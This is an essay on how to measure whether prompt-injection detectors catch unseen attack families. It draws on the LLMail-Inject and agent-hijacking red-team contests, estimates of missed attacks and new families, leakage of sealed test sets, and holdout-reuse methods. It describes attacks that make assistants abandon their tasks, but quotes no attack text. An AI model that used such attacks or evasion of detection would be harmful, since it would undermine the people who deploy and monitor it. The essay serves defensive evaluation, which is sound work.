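Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2025) lists the contest's aims as improving defences and making the attacks better known. The scoring rewarded success whether or not a technique was new. In the second phase, a blocklist stopped close paraphrases of earlier entries, which encouraged new wording but not necessarily new techniques. Every contestant was also trying to make the assistant do the same thing, so the entries cover only a narrow range of possible attacks.

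The number of families in the data depends on the method used to count them. A language model sorted the successful second-phase attacks into 12 technique families. One automatic clustering method produced 500 groups from the full collection, and another produced 198 but left 92,615 texts ungrouped. A detector's recall on contest entries therefore can't be treated as its recall on new families.

The released data could support a better test, because each record includes a time and a team identifier. Independent analysts could define the families, find the earliest entries from each and check whether a detector built before the contest flagged them. They would also need to know what that detector was trained on, but the training data for Microsoft's classifier are private.

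### Misses that leave no record

The contest organisers could count misses because they controlled the assistant and knew that every entry was an attempted attack. A company using a detector has neither advantage. Its analysts can check the inputs that the detector flagged and work out its precision, but a missed attack looks like any other input in the log. The company learns of a missed attack only if the attack causes visible harm or a second check, such as active monitoring, reveals it. A month without reported incidents could mean that the detector worked, that nobody attacked, or that a successful attack went unnoticed.

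The most direct remedy is to review a random sample of the unflagged inputs, but this takes a lot of reading when attacks are rare. In the earlier example of a million inputs a day, the detector missed ten attacks. A reviewer who read 10,000 of that day's unflagged inputs would have only about a 10% chance of finding at least one of them, and would have to read roughly 300,000 to raise that chance to 95%. Operators therefore have reason to look for estimates that use only the attacks they have already found.

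### Estimating missed attacks from two detectors

Ecologists face a similar problem when they count fish in a lake. They catch some, tag them and release them, then see how many tagged fish turn up in a second catch. This method, capture-recapture, also works with two inspectors looking for defects or two detectors screening the same traffic. If the detectors find n₁ and n₂ attacks, with m in common, the estimated total is

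N = n₁ · n₂ / m.

Suppose detector A finds 80 attacks, detector B finds 60, and 40 of these are found by both. B caught 40 of A's 80, so its recall appears to be 50%. Its 60 attacks should then be half of the total, which gives 80 × 60 / 40 = 120. The two detectors found 100 different attacks between them, so the estimate implies that there are another 20 that neither found.

The calculation assumes independent samples and an equal chance of catching each member of the population, as *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) explains. Detectors trained on the same data are likely to violate both assumptions because some attacks are easier to detect than others, and the same ones are easy for both detectors. The estimate also leaves out any new family of attacks that both detectors miss. If the traffic also contained 30 such attacks, the counts would still be 80, 60 and 40 and the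 estimate would still be 120, but the true total would be 150.

One can measure the error of capture-recapture on the LLMail-Inject data because the organisers know the true number of attacks. Abdelnabi and colleagues report the recall of each detector and of several pairs on 25,323 first-phase attacks. From those figures one can calculate how many missed attacks the method would have predicted.

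| Pair of detectors | Missed by both, estimated | Missed by both, actual |
|---|---|---|
| TaskTracker on Phi-3 and on Phi-4 | about 270 | about 1,850 |
| Text classifier and TaskTracker on Phi-4 | about 620 | about 1,920 |
| Text classifier and TaskTracker on Phi-3 | about 1,970 | about 2,790 |

The two TaskTracker probes were trained on the same data, and their estimate was about a seventh of the true number. Pairing TaskTracker with the text classifier gave two better estimates, but both were still too low. An operator who tries the method should use detectors that differ in design as well as training data, and treat the result as a minimum.

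*Statistical Estimation of Malware Detection Metrics in the Absence of Ground Truth* (2018) addressed a related problem in antivirus research by comparing products' verdicts to estimate their error rates. One product's estimated false-positive rate was 18.7% when the comparison included 47 products, but 5.8% when it included only four popular ones.

Capture-recapture also needs a fixed population. The attacks in last month's log meet that condition, but people can keep inventing new ones. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) similarly argues that an estimate of how many software flaws remain may have little value if developers keep changing the code. Spring (2023), in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, finds no reason to think that the supply of undiscovered flaws is limited in practice. The supply of possible injections is unlikely to be smaller,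 since an attacker can write them in ordinary language.

### Estimating how often new families appear

A second estimate, which I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed, concerns families instead of individual attacks. If an operator has confirmed n attacks, and f₁ of them are the only known member of their family, then

chance that the next attack belongs to a new family ≈ f₁ / n.

With 200 confirmed attacks, 12 of them alone in their family, the chance that the next attack belongs to a new family is 12 / 200 = 6%, or about one in 17. This is because each of those 12 would have looked new if it had arrived last, while each of the other 188 would have matched a family already seen.

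Software testers use the same formula when they feed a program random inputs to find faults. *STADS* (2018) treats each kind of program behaviour as a species and estimates the chance that the next input will reveal a new one. According to *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018), if testing has found no error, the estimate gives an upper bound on the chance that the next input will expose one. This works because the same tool generates every input in the same way, whereas attackers can change their methods at any time. If a new technique spreads on a forum tomorrow, most of next week's attacks may belong to a new family, whatever the last 200 were like.

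The 200 confirmed attacks also include only those that somebody found. If a detector misses every member of a new family, that family isn't among the 12, and the 6% is too low. *Computer activity learning from system call time series* (2017) used similar methods to estimate that 1,700 to 5,200 families of Windows malware were in circulation. It cautions that its sample reflected which malware was likely to get past firewalls and antivirus software.

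For Khodayari and colleagues' web injections, the result depends on whether one counts injections or hosts. Of their 363 templates, 144 appear only once, so counting injections, the formula gives 144 / 15,387, or 0.9%. But many of the injections are copies on the same site, including 1,463 copies of one template on two hosts. At least 148 templates appear on only one host, so counting each of the 2,042 hosts once, and assuming one template per host, gives at least 148 / 2,042, or 7%. Neither figure measures new techniques, because a template is a form of wording and 99% of the injections use the same basic technique of telling the model to abandon its task.

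### Who names new families

People usually identify and name new families, sometimes with help from software. A research team at the security company CrowdStrike (2026) maintains a list of injection techniques and added 18 in July 2026, bringing the total to more than 200. Khodayari and colleagues used software to group injections with similar meanings, and two researchers then labelled each group's purpose. A language model produced the 12 families in the contest data, but it was sorting attacks that the organisers already knew had worked.

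Palo Alto Networks, another security company, comes closest to reporting a discovery by a deployed detector. It says its detections on real websites revealed "previously undocumented attacker intents", including an attempt to get past an AI system that reviews advertisements. But an attacker can pursue a new intent with an old technique. Neither Palo Alto Networks nor CrowdStrike documents a case in which a deployed detector flagged a new technique before people had described it.

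Such cases may still have occurred without anyone noticing. An ordinary detector raises the same alarm for new and old techniques, so an analyst could easily file the first example of a new family with the day's other alerts. Once analysts had named a technique, a vendor that stores its alerts could search them for earlier examples and publish the date of each alert and the version of the detector that raised it.

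## Testing on unseen attacks without leaking them

A new attack can test a claim about unseen attacks only until the detector's maker obtains it. Running the test may reveal the attack to the maker, and publishing the results may reveal it to everyone. Testers therefore have to keep the attacks secret while still letting outsiders check the test.

### Four ways for a test to leak

How much a leak damages the test depends on what leaked and on which of the four claims (rewording, unseen family, novelty or discovery) the test is meant to support.

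| Leak | What gets out | Claims it undermines |
|---|---|---|
| A public test set enters training data | The attacks, to any maker who trains on them | Unseen family and novelty, and also rewording if the training data contain the exact texts |
| A tester queries a hosted detector | Every test input, to the maker | Unseen family, novelty and discovery, in later tests with the same families |
| A maker tests many versions on one set | Scores showing which changes help on that set | Any claim with a stated rate, including rewording |
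| A tester publishes the attacks with the results | Working text, to attackers and makers | None in the test already run, but afterwards the same families can test only rewording |

The discovery claim is especially hard to verify for hosted detectors. The maker's staff could read the incoming inputs, recognise a new attack family themselves and write the description that the company credits to its tool, and an outsider couldn't tell.

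Repeated testing can inflate a detector's score even if the maker never reads an attack. Suppose a maker builds 20 versions of a detector, each of which would catch 80% of new families in the long run, then tests them all on the same 40 families and advertises the best result. If the versions' errors are independent, the best score will average about 91%, although no version is better than the others. Versions of one product usually make similar errors, so the real inflation would be smaller. But a maker who also uses each score to design the next version can add to it.

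### Keeping the attacks from the maker

A sealed test set, which neither the maker nor the public has seen, prevents the first leak. It takes more work than a public one because somebody has to write new attacks. Other laboratories also can't repeat the test.

Sending the test set to a hosted detector exposes the attacks to the detector's maker. The safest alternative is to run the detector on the tester's own machines, without an internet connection. The maker then has to hand over a copy of its product, which a thief could use to practise attacks in private. The copy also lacks anything the hosted service adds, such as the rapid updates that ActiveFence advertises. An offline test is therefore a good way to measure whether a frozen detector recognises new attack families, but a poorer guide to the protection that customers of the hosted service get.

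If the maker refuses to supply a copy of the detector, the tester can limit scoring to the detector's first verdict on each input, so that the maker can't improve its score by learning from one attempt and asking for another. But the maker could still learn from the first 24 variants of an attack family before receiving the 25th. The tester should therefore send all the inputs within a short period, in random order and mixed with benign ones, and get the maker to keep the version fixed, though the tester has to trust the maker to do so. The tester should also state in advance how failed queries will be handled, because resending only some of them can change the result.

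Vendors don't always cooperate with independent evaluation. Palit and Woods (2025), in *Evaluating the Efficacy of LLM Safety Solutions*, made vendors' openness to it one of their three research questions. They found 13 security tools on the market in the summer of 2024, four open-source and nine proprietary. They downloaded the open-source tools and asked the proprietary vendors for trial or limited access. They tested seven of the 13 tools and attributed the gap to vendors not participating.

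Palit and Woods report that only four of the nine vendors offered free trials, and they single out Lakera for giving them free access. They mention testing four proprietary tools but give results for three: Lakera Guard, Calypso AI Moderator and Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield. Lakera Guard and Calypso's tool can both run on a customer's own machines, so some commercial products can be tested offline. The sample is small and two years old, and a vendor that ignores two university researchers might answer a large customer. Palit and Woods suggest that a more influential body, such as MITRE, could get more vendors to take part.

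The study also illustrates how hard it is to detect the first leak from scores alone. Every tool was more accurate on Deepset, a public set of 662 prompts, than on the researchers' own 500 prompts. Palit and Woods suggest that Deepset's attacks are simpler and that many of the tools may have been trained on them. But accuracy also counts correct verdicts on benign prompts, which make up 60% of Deepset and 24% of the new set. A detector that never flagged anything would therefore score 60% on Deepset and 24% on the new set.

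Recall is a better guide than accuracy. It rose from 50% to 71% for Lakera Guard but fell from 60% to 41% for Protect AI's LLM Guard. Four of the eight detectors compared (one tool supplied two) had higher recall on the public set, and the other four had lower. Some may have been trained on Deepset, but the general rise in accuracy is poor evidence of that. Palit and Woods propose repeating the test over time to see whether vendors train on what users send, which would measure the second leak directly.

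### Committing to a test before running it

Secrecy protects the test from the detector's maker, but it also lets a dishonest tester change the test without anyone knowing. The tester could, for example, drop the attack families that a favoured detector missed. A cryptographic hash prevents this. The hash function SHA-256, for example, turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters. Changing one letter of the file produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second file with the same string.

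Before the test, the tester publishes

c = H(test set + r),

where H is the hash function and r is a long random number that the tester keeps secret. After the test, the tester releases the test set and r, and anyone can recompute c. Without r, an outsider who suspected that a short file contained a particular attack could hash the guess and compare the results. The file should also include the family definitions, the threshold and the rule for passing, because a tester could change any of these after seeing the scores.

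The hash proves that the file existed on the publication date and hasn't changed since. It doesn't prove that the attacks were secret or new, or that the tester prepared only one set. A tester could publish ten hashes under different names and later open the one with the most convenient result. A public register that links every hash to a named test would make this harder. Shire and Kim published checksums for PIDS-Bench, but because the data are public too, these only let users confirm that they have the same files.

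Checking a hash normally requires publishing the attacks, which is the fourth leak. A tester can reduce the harm by hashing each item separately, with its own random number, and then hashing the list of hashes. An auditor can then check a random sample of items while the rest remain secret. The tester can also delay releasing everything until makers have had time to respond.

### Reusing a sealed set

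New attacks take a lot of work to create, so testers want to use them more than once. The simplest safe policy is to retire each attack after one test, but two well-known methods let testers answer repeated questions from the same data.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, call theirs Thresholdout. It compares a detector's accuracy on data that the maker already has with its accuracy on the sealed set, the holdout:

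1. If the two figures differ by less than a threshold T, give or take some random noise, the tester reports the figure for the maker's own data.
2. If they differ by more, the tester reports the sealed figure with noise added and deducts one from a budget, B.
3. When the budget reaches zero, the tester stops answering.

Suppose T is 4 points. If a version scores 91% on the maker's data and 90% on the sealed data, the tester reports 91%, so the maker learns only that the two scores are close. If another version scores 97% and 84%, it has probably learned peculiarities of the maker's data, so the tester adds noise to the sealed score, reports something like 83.7%, and reduces the budget. The noise hides the influence of any single sealed item, which prevents the maker from gradually reconstructing the sealed set.

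The guarantee covers m questions, even if each depends on the previous answers. With probability at least 1 − β, every answer is within τ of the true value until the budget runs out, provided that the number of sealed items n is at least a constant times

(ln(m/β) / τ²) · min{B, √(B · ln(ln(m/β)/τ))}.

The number of questions appears only inside logarithms, so a modest increase in n allows many more questions. Questions that expose a large gap require a much larger increase because they use up the budget.

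Dwork and colleagues demonstrated the danger of reusing a holdout with artificial data. They generated 10,000 training and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random features and a random label, so no classifier could be right more than half the time. They then simulated an analyst who kept the features that correlated with the labels in both sets and combined 500 of them into a classifier. Its accuracy on the reused holdout was over 63%. When Thresholdout controlled access to the holdout, the reported accuracy stayed close to the true 50%.

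That experiment used looser settings than the proof requires. Under the proof's constants, answering 100 questions with a budget of ten and an error of at most five points, at 95% confidence, would require about 55 million sealed items. The theorem therefore explains why the method works, but a tester with 1,000 attacks can't use it to determine how far to trust the method.

Using it for new attack families is also difficult. The maker's data contain known families and the sealed set contains new ones, so accuracy on the two may differ widely even if the maker has never tuned to the test. Every question would then use up budget. Dwork and colleagues note that the figure compared with the sealed result can come from any source, so the maker could instead submit a forecast of that result, and would get many answers if its forecasts were accurate.

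Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, address public leaderboards, where competitors submit many entries and try to improve their rank. Their method reveals a new score only if it beats the competitor's previous best by a margin η. If e is the new version's error rate on the sealed set and R is the error rate on the board, then

new R = e, rounded to the nearest multiple of η, if e < R − η; otherwise R stays the same.

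If η is one percentage point and the board shows a 20% error rate, a version with 19.5% errors doesn't change the board, but one with 18.6% changes it to 19%. The competitor therefore can't learn from small differences between versions, many of which are due to chance.

After k submissions on n items, the Ladder's error is at most on the order of (log k / n)^(1/3), and Blum and Hardt prove that no method can do better than the order of (log k / n)^(1/2). On an ordinary leaderboard, a determined competitor can produce an error on the order of (k / n)^(1/2). Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 multiplies (k / n)^(1/2) by ten but increases the Ladder's bound by only 26%.

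Determined competitors may be rare. Blum and Hardt also recomputed the rankings of a real Kaggle contest with 1,785 scored submissions from 200 teams. The original leaderboard showed little overfitting, and the Ladder produced almost the same ranking. This is weak reassurance, because a security vendor has more to gain from a good score than most hobbyists do.

The Ladder's guarantee covers only each competitor's best score, and it weakens if one competitor uses several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) found that the number of test items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts, so a vendor with two brands could need a test twice as large. Kaggle contestants receive the test inputs and submit only labels. Testing on unseen attacks this way would reveal them to the detector's maker, so the maker would have to submit the detector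 instead.

Both guarantees assume the test items are independent draws from one population. Twenty-five variants of one family aren't independent, so for a claim about families, a set of 1,000 attacks may amount to only 40 items. Thresholdout and the Ladder therefore suit large tests of the rewording claim better. For the unseen-family claim, retiring the families after one test is safer. Retiring them makes results from different years harder to compare, but a tester can run an old detector on each new set to measure whether the set has become harder.

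### Showing that the attacks are new

The tester should write the attacks after the maker freezes the detector. This keeps copies of them out of the training data unless the tester reuses old text, but the attacks may still use old techniques.

Testers can search public collections for exact copies by comparing hashes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), describes a contest whose organisers used hashes to remove duplicate entries that targeted the same model and scenario. This catches an entrant who submits the same text twice, but misses a copy with one comma changed.

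Finding near-duplicates requires a measure of overlap. One common measure divides each text into all its sequences of five consecutive words and computes

overlap = (sequences in both texts) / (sequences in either text).

A 12-word sentence contains eight five-word sequences. Replacing the sixth word changes five of them and leaves three, so the overlap with the original is 3 / 13, or 23%. A tester who looked only for overlaps above 80% would call this sentence new. Measured by single words, the overlap is 11 / 13, or 85%. Injections are often short, so a tester should use several measures, including one that compares meaning, and check whether one text contains the other, as Szczepaniak and colleagues did.

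These searches find familiar wording, but to judge whether a family is new, the tester needs analysts who know the published techniques and haven't seen the detector's results. The maker may also hold unpublished attacks. It could search its own data after the test and report any matches, but outsiders would have to trust it to do so honestly.

Testers can also only try attacks they think of. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack AI agents and succeeded 8,648 times. A few skilled participants disproportionately influenced the results, and some strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios. Thousands of successful attacks can therefore come from relatively few people and ideas.

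Automated attackers can search more widely than human testers. OpenAI trained a model called GPT-Red to find injections by rewarding it for successful attacks on other models, while training those models to resist. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) reports that it succeeded in 84% of scenarios on a replica of this contest, which was outside its training set. Human testers succeeded in 13%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI*. OpenAI made the comparison itself, the target was a language model rather than a detector, and a higher success rate doesn't mean that GPT-Red found more families of attack. Still, the result suggests that human testers miss many working attacks.

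Several teams working separately, along with an automated attacker, should produce a wider range of attack families, though not a random sample of future ones.

### Who holds the withheld attacks

If testers publish nothing, outsiders can't find mislabelled attacks or notice that 40 supposed families are really 10. Shire and Kim similarly criticize two open detectors whose makers report results that nobody else can verify because the test sets are private. Publishing everything lets others find such mistakes but also gives attackers tested material.

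As a compromise, the contest organisers built a benchmark of 2,679 successful attacks and published the software for running it, but withheld most of the attack texts. Dziemian and colleagues released only 95 attacks, about 3.5% of the benchmark, all of which had worked against an open model from Alibaba but failed against every closed model. Researchers can ask the organisers to run the full benchmark for them. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a similar arrangement after an earlier contest, with a set of 4,700 attacks that its creators intended to keep as a private leaderboard and refresh through later contests.

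"Withheld" here means withheld from the public. The participating AI companies received the attacks on their own models and on open models, and two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), received all the attacks. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* says the center will use the data to advise on future contests and improve its own security measurements, but mentions no plan to publish the data.

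This sharing helps companies repair their models, but it limits later tests that use the same attacks. Meta took part in the contest and makes the Prompt Guard detector. Nothing indicates that Meta trained a detector on the shared attacks, but a tester could no longer assume that Meta had not seen them.

Gray Swan, the security company that runs the contest platform, also has a commercial interest. It uses contest data to train Cygnal, a product that screens models' inputs and outputs, according to Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*. Comparing Cygnal with a rival on those attacks would therefore favour Cygnal. Gray Swan (2026) says it pays for its public evaluations itself, keeps editorial control and has a published policy on conflicts of interest. These safeguards help against pressure from customers, but the attacks would still not be new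 to Cygnal.

Replacing test attacks frequently reduces the need to keep them secret permanently. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists contest rounds in late 2025, the first quarter of 2026, and April, June, July and August. Once a new round has replaced an old set, the old attacks are less useful as a test, and the remaining reason to withhold them is the harm they could do.

Secrecy is clearly worth its drawbacks during a test, because a leaked attack set can't test the claim. Afterwards, the tester can publish the recall for each attack family, with a general description of the technique but no attack text. Readers need enough detail to judge whether two families differ, but that detail may help an attacker. At least one outside body with no product to sell should therefore receive the full text and confirm that the families are distinct and the labels are correct.

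### An invented test from start to finish

Suppose a maker claims that its detector catches more than 80% of the attacks in at least 80% of new families, while flagging 0.1% of ordinary business email.

1. On January 15, the maker freezes the detector and gives the tester an offline copy. The tester sets the threshold so that the detector flags 0.1% of a separate sample of ordinary email, and publishes a hash of the software and threshold.
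2. Over the next two months, three teams without access to the detector write new attacks. The tester searches public collections for near-duplicates, and independent analysts reject any family that someone has already described. Forty families remain, with 25 variants each, and every variant diverts at least one test assistant from its task.
3. The tester adds 100,000 benign inputs: 80,000 ordinary emails, 10,000 hard benign texts that resemble attacks, and 10,000 harmless texts that match the new attacks in source, language and format.
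4. There are two controls. One is a set of fresh variants from ten known families. The other is a keyword filter, which the tester builds from attacks that were public on January 15.
5. The tester publishes a hash of the test set, the family definitions and the passing rule, then runs the detector and the filter once, in random order.

| Result | Detector | Keyword filter |
|---|---|---|
| New families with recall above 80% | 34 of 40 | 9 of 40 |
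| Known families with recall above 80% | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Ordinary email flagged | 84 of 80,000 (0.105%) | 72 of 80,000 (0.09%) |
| Hard benign texts flagged | 190 of 10,000 (1.9%) | 2,300 of 10,000 (23%) |
| Matched benign texts flagged | 30 of 10,000 (0.3%) | 11 of 10,000 (0.11%) |

The detector passed on 34 of the 40 new families, or 85%. The exact binomial 95% interval is 70.2% to 94.3%. If the true share of families it passes on were 70.2%, there would be a 2.5% chance of 34 or more passes out of 40. If the true share were 94.3%, there would be a 2.5% chance of 34 or fewer.

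The maker's claimed 80% lies inside the interval, so the test neither refutes nor establishes the claim. The lower limit would have been above 80% only if the detector had passed on at least 38 of the 40. The result does support a claim of at least 70%.

A family counts as caught if the detector flags at least 21 of its 25 variants, so chance can also affect the result. If the detector's true recall on a family is 70%, the family would still count as caught 9% of the time. If it is 90%, the family would count as missed 10% of the time. More variants per family would reduce these errors.

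The known families were a check that the software was working. If the detector had missed those too, the tester would have suspected a faulty installation before blaming the new techniques. The keyword filter's success on nine new families suggests that their wording was familiar even if their techniques weren't. The detector also caught all nine. Excluding them, it caught 25 of 31, with an interval from 63% to 93%. That is a fairer estimate for families that don't contain stock phrases.

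The false alarm rate on ordinary email was consistent with the promised 0.1%. The rate on matched benign texts was three times as high but still far below the detector's recall on the new attacks, so the detector wasn't simply flagging unfamiliar text. On hard benign texts, the rate was 19 times the promised one, which would matter to a company whose staff often write about security.

The detector only raises an alarm, so the result doesn't measure novelty or discovery. It also doesn't measure how the detector performs against attackers who can practise on it, because the three teams never had access to it. After the test, the tester gives the maker the six missed families so that the maker can retrain the detector, and starts collecting new families to test the next version.
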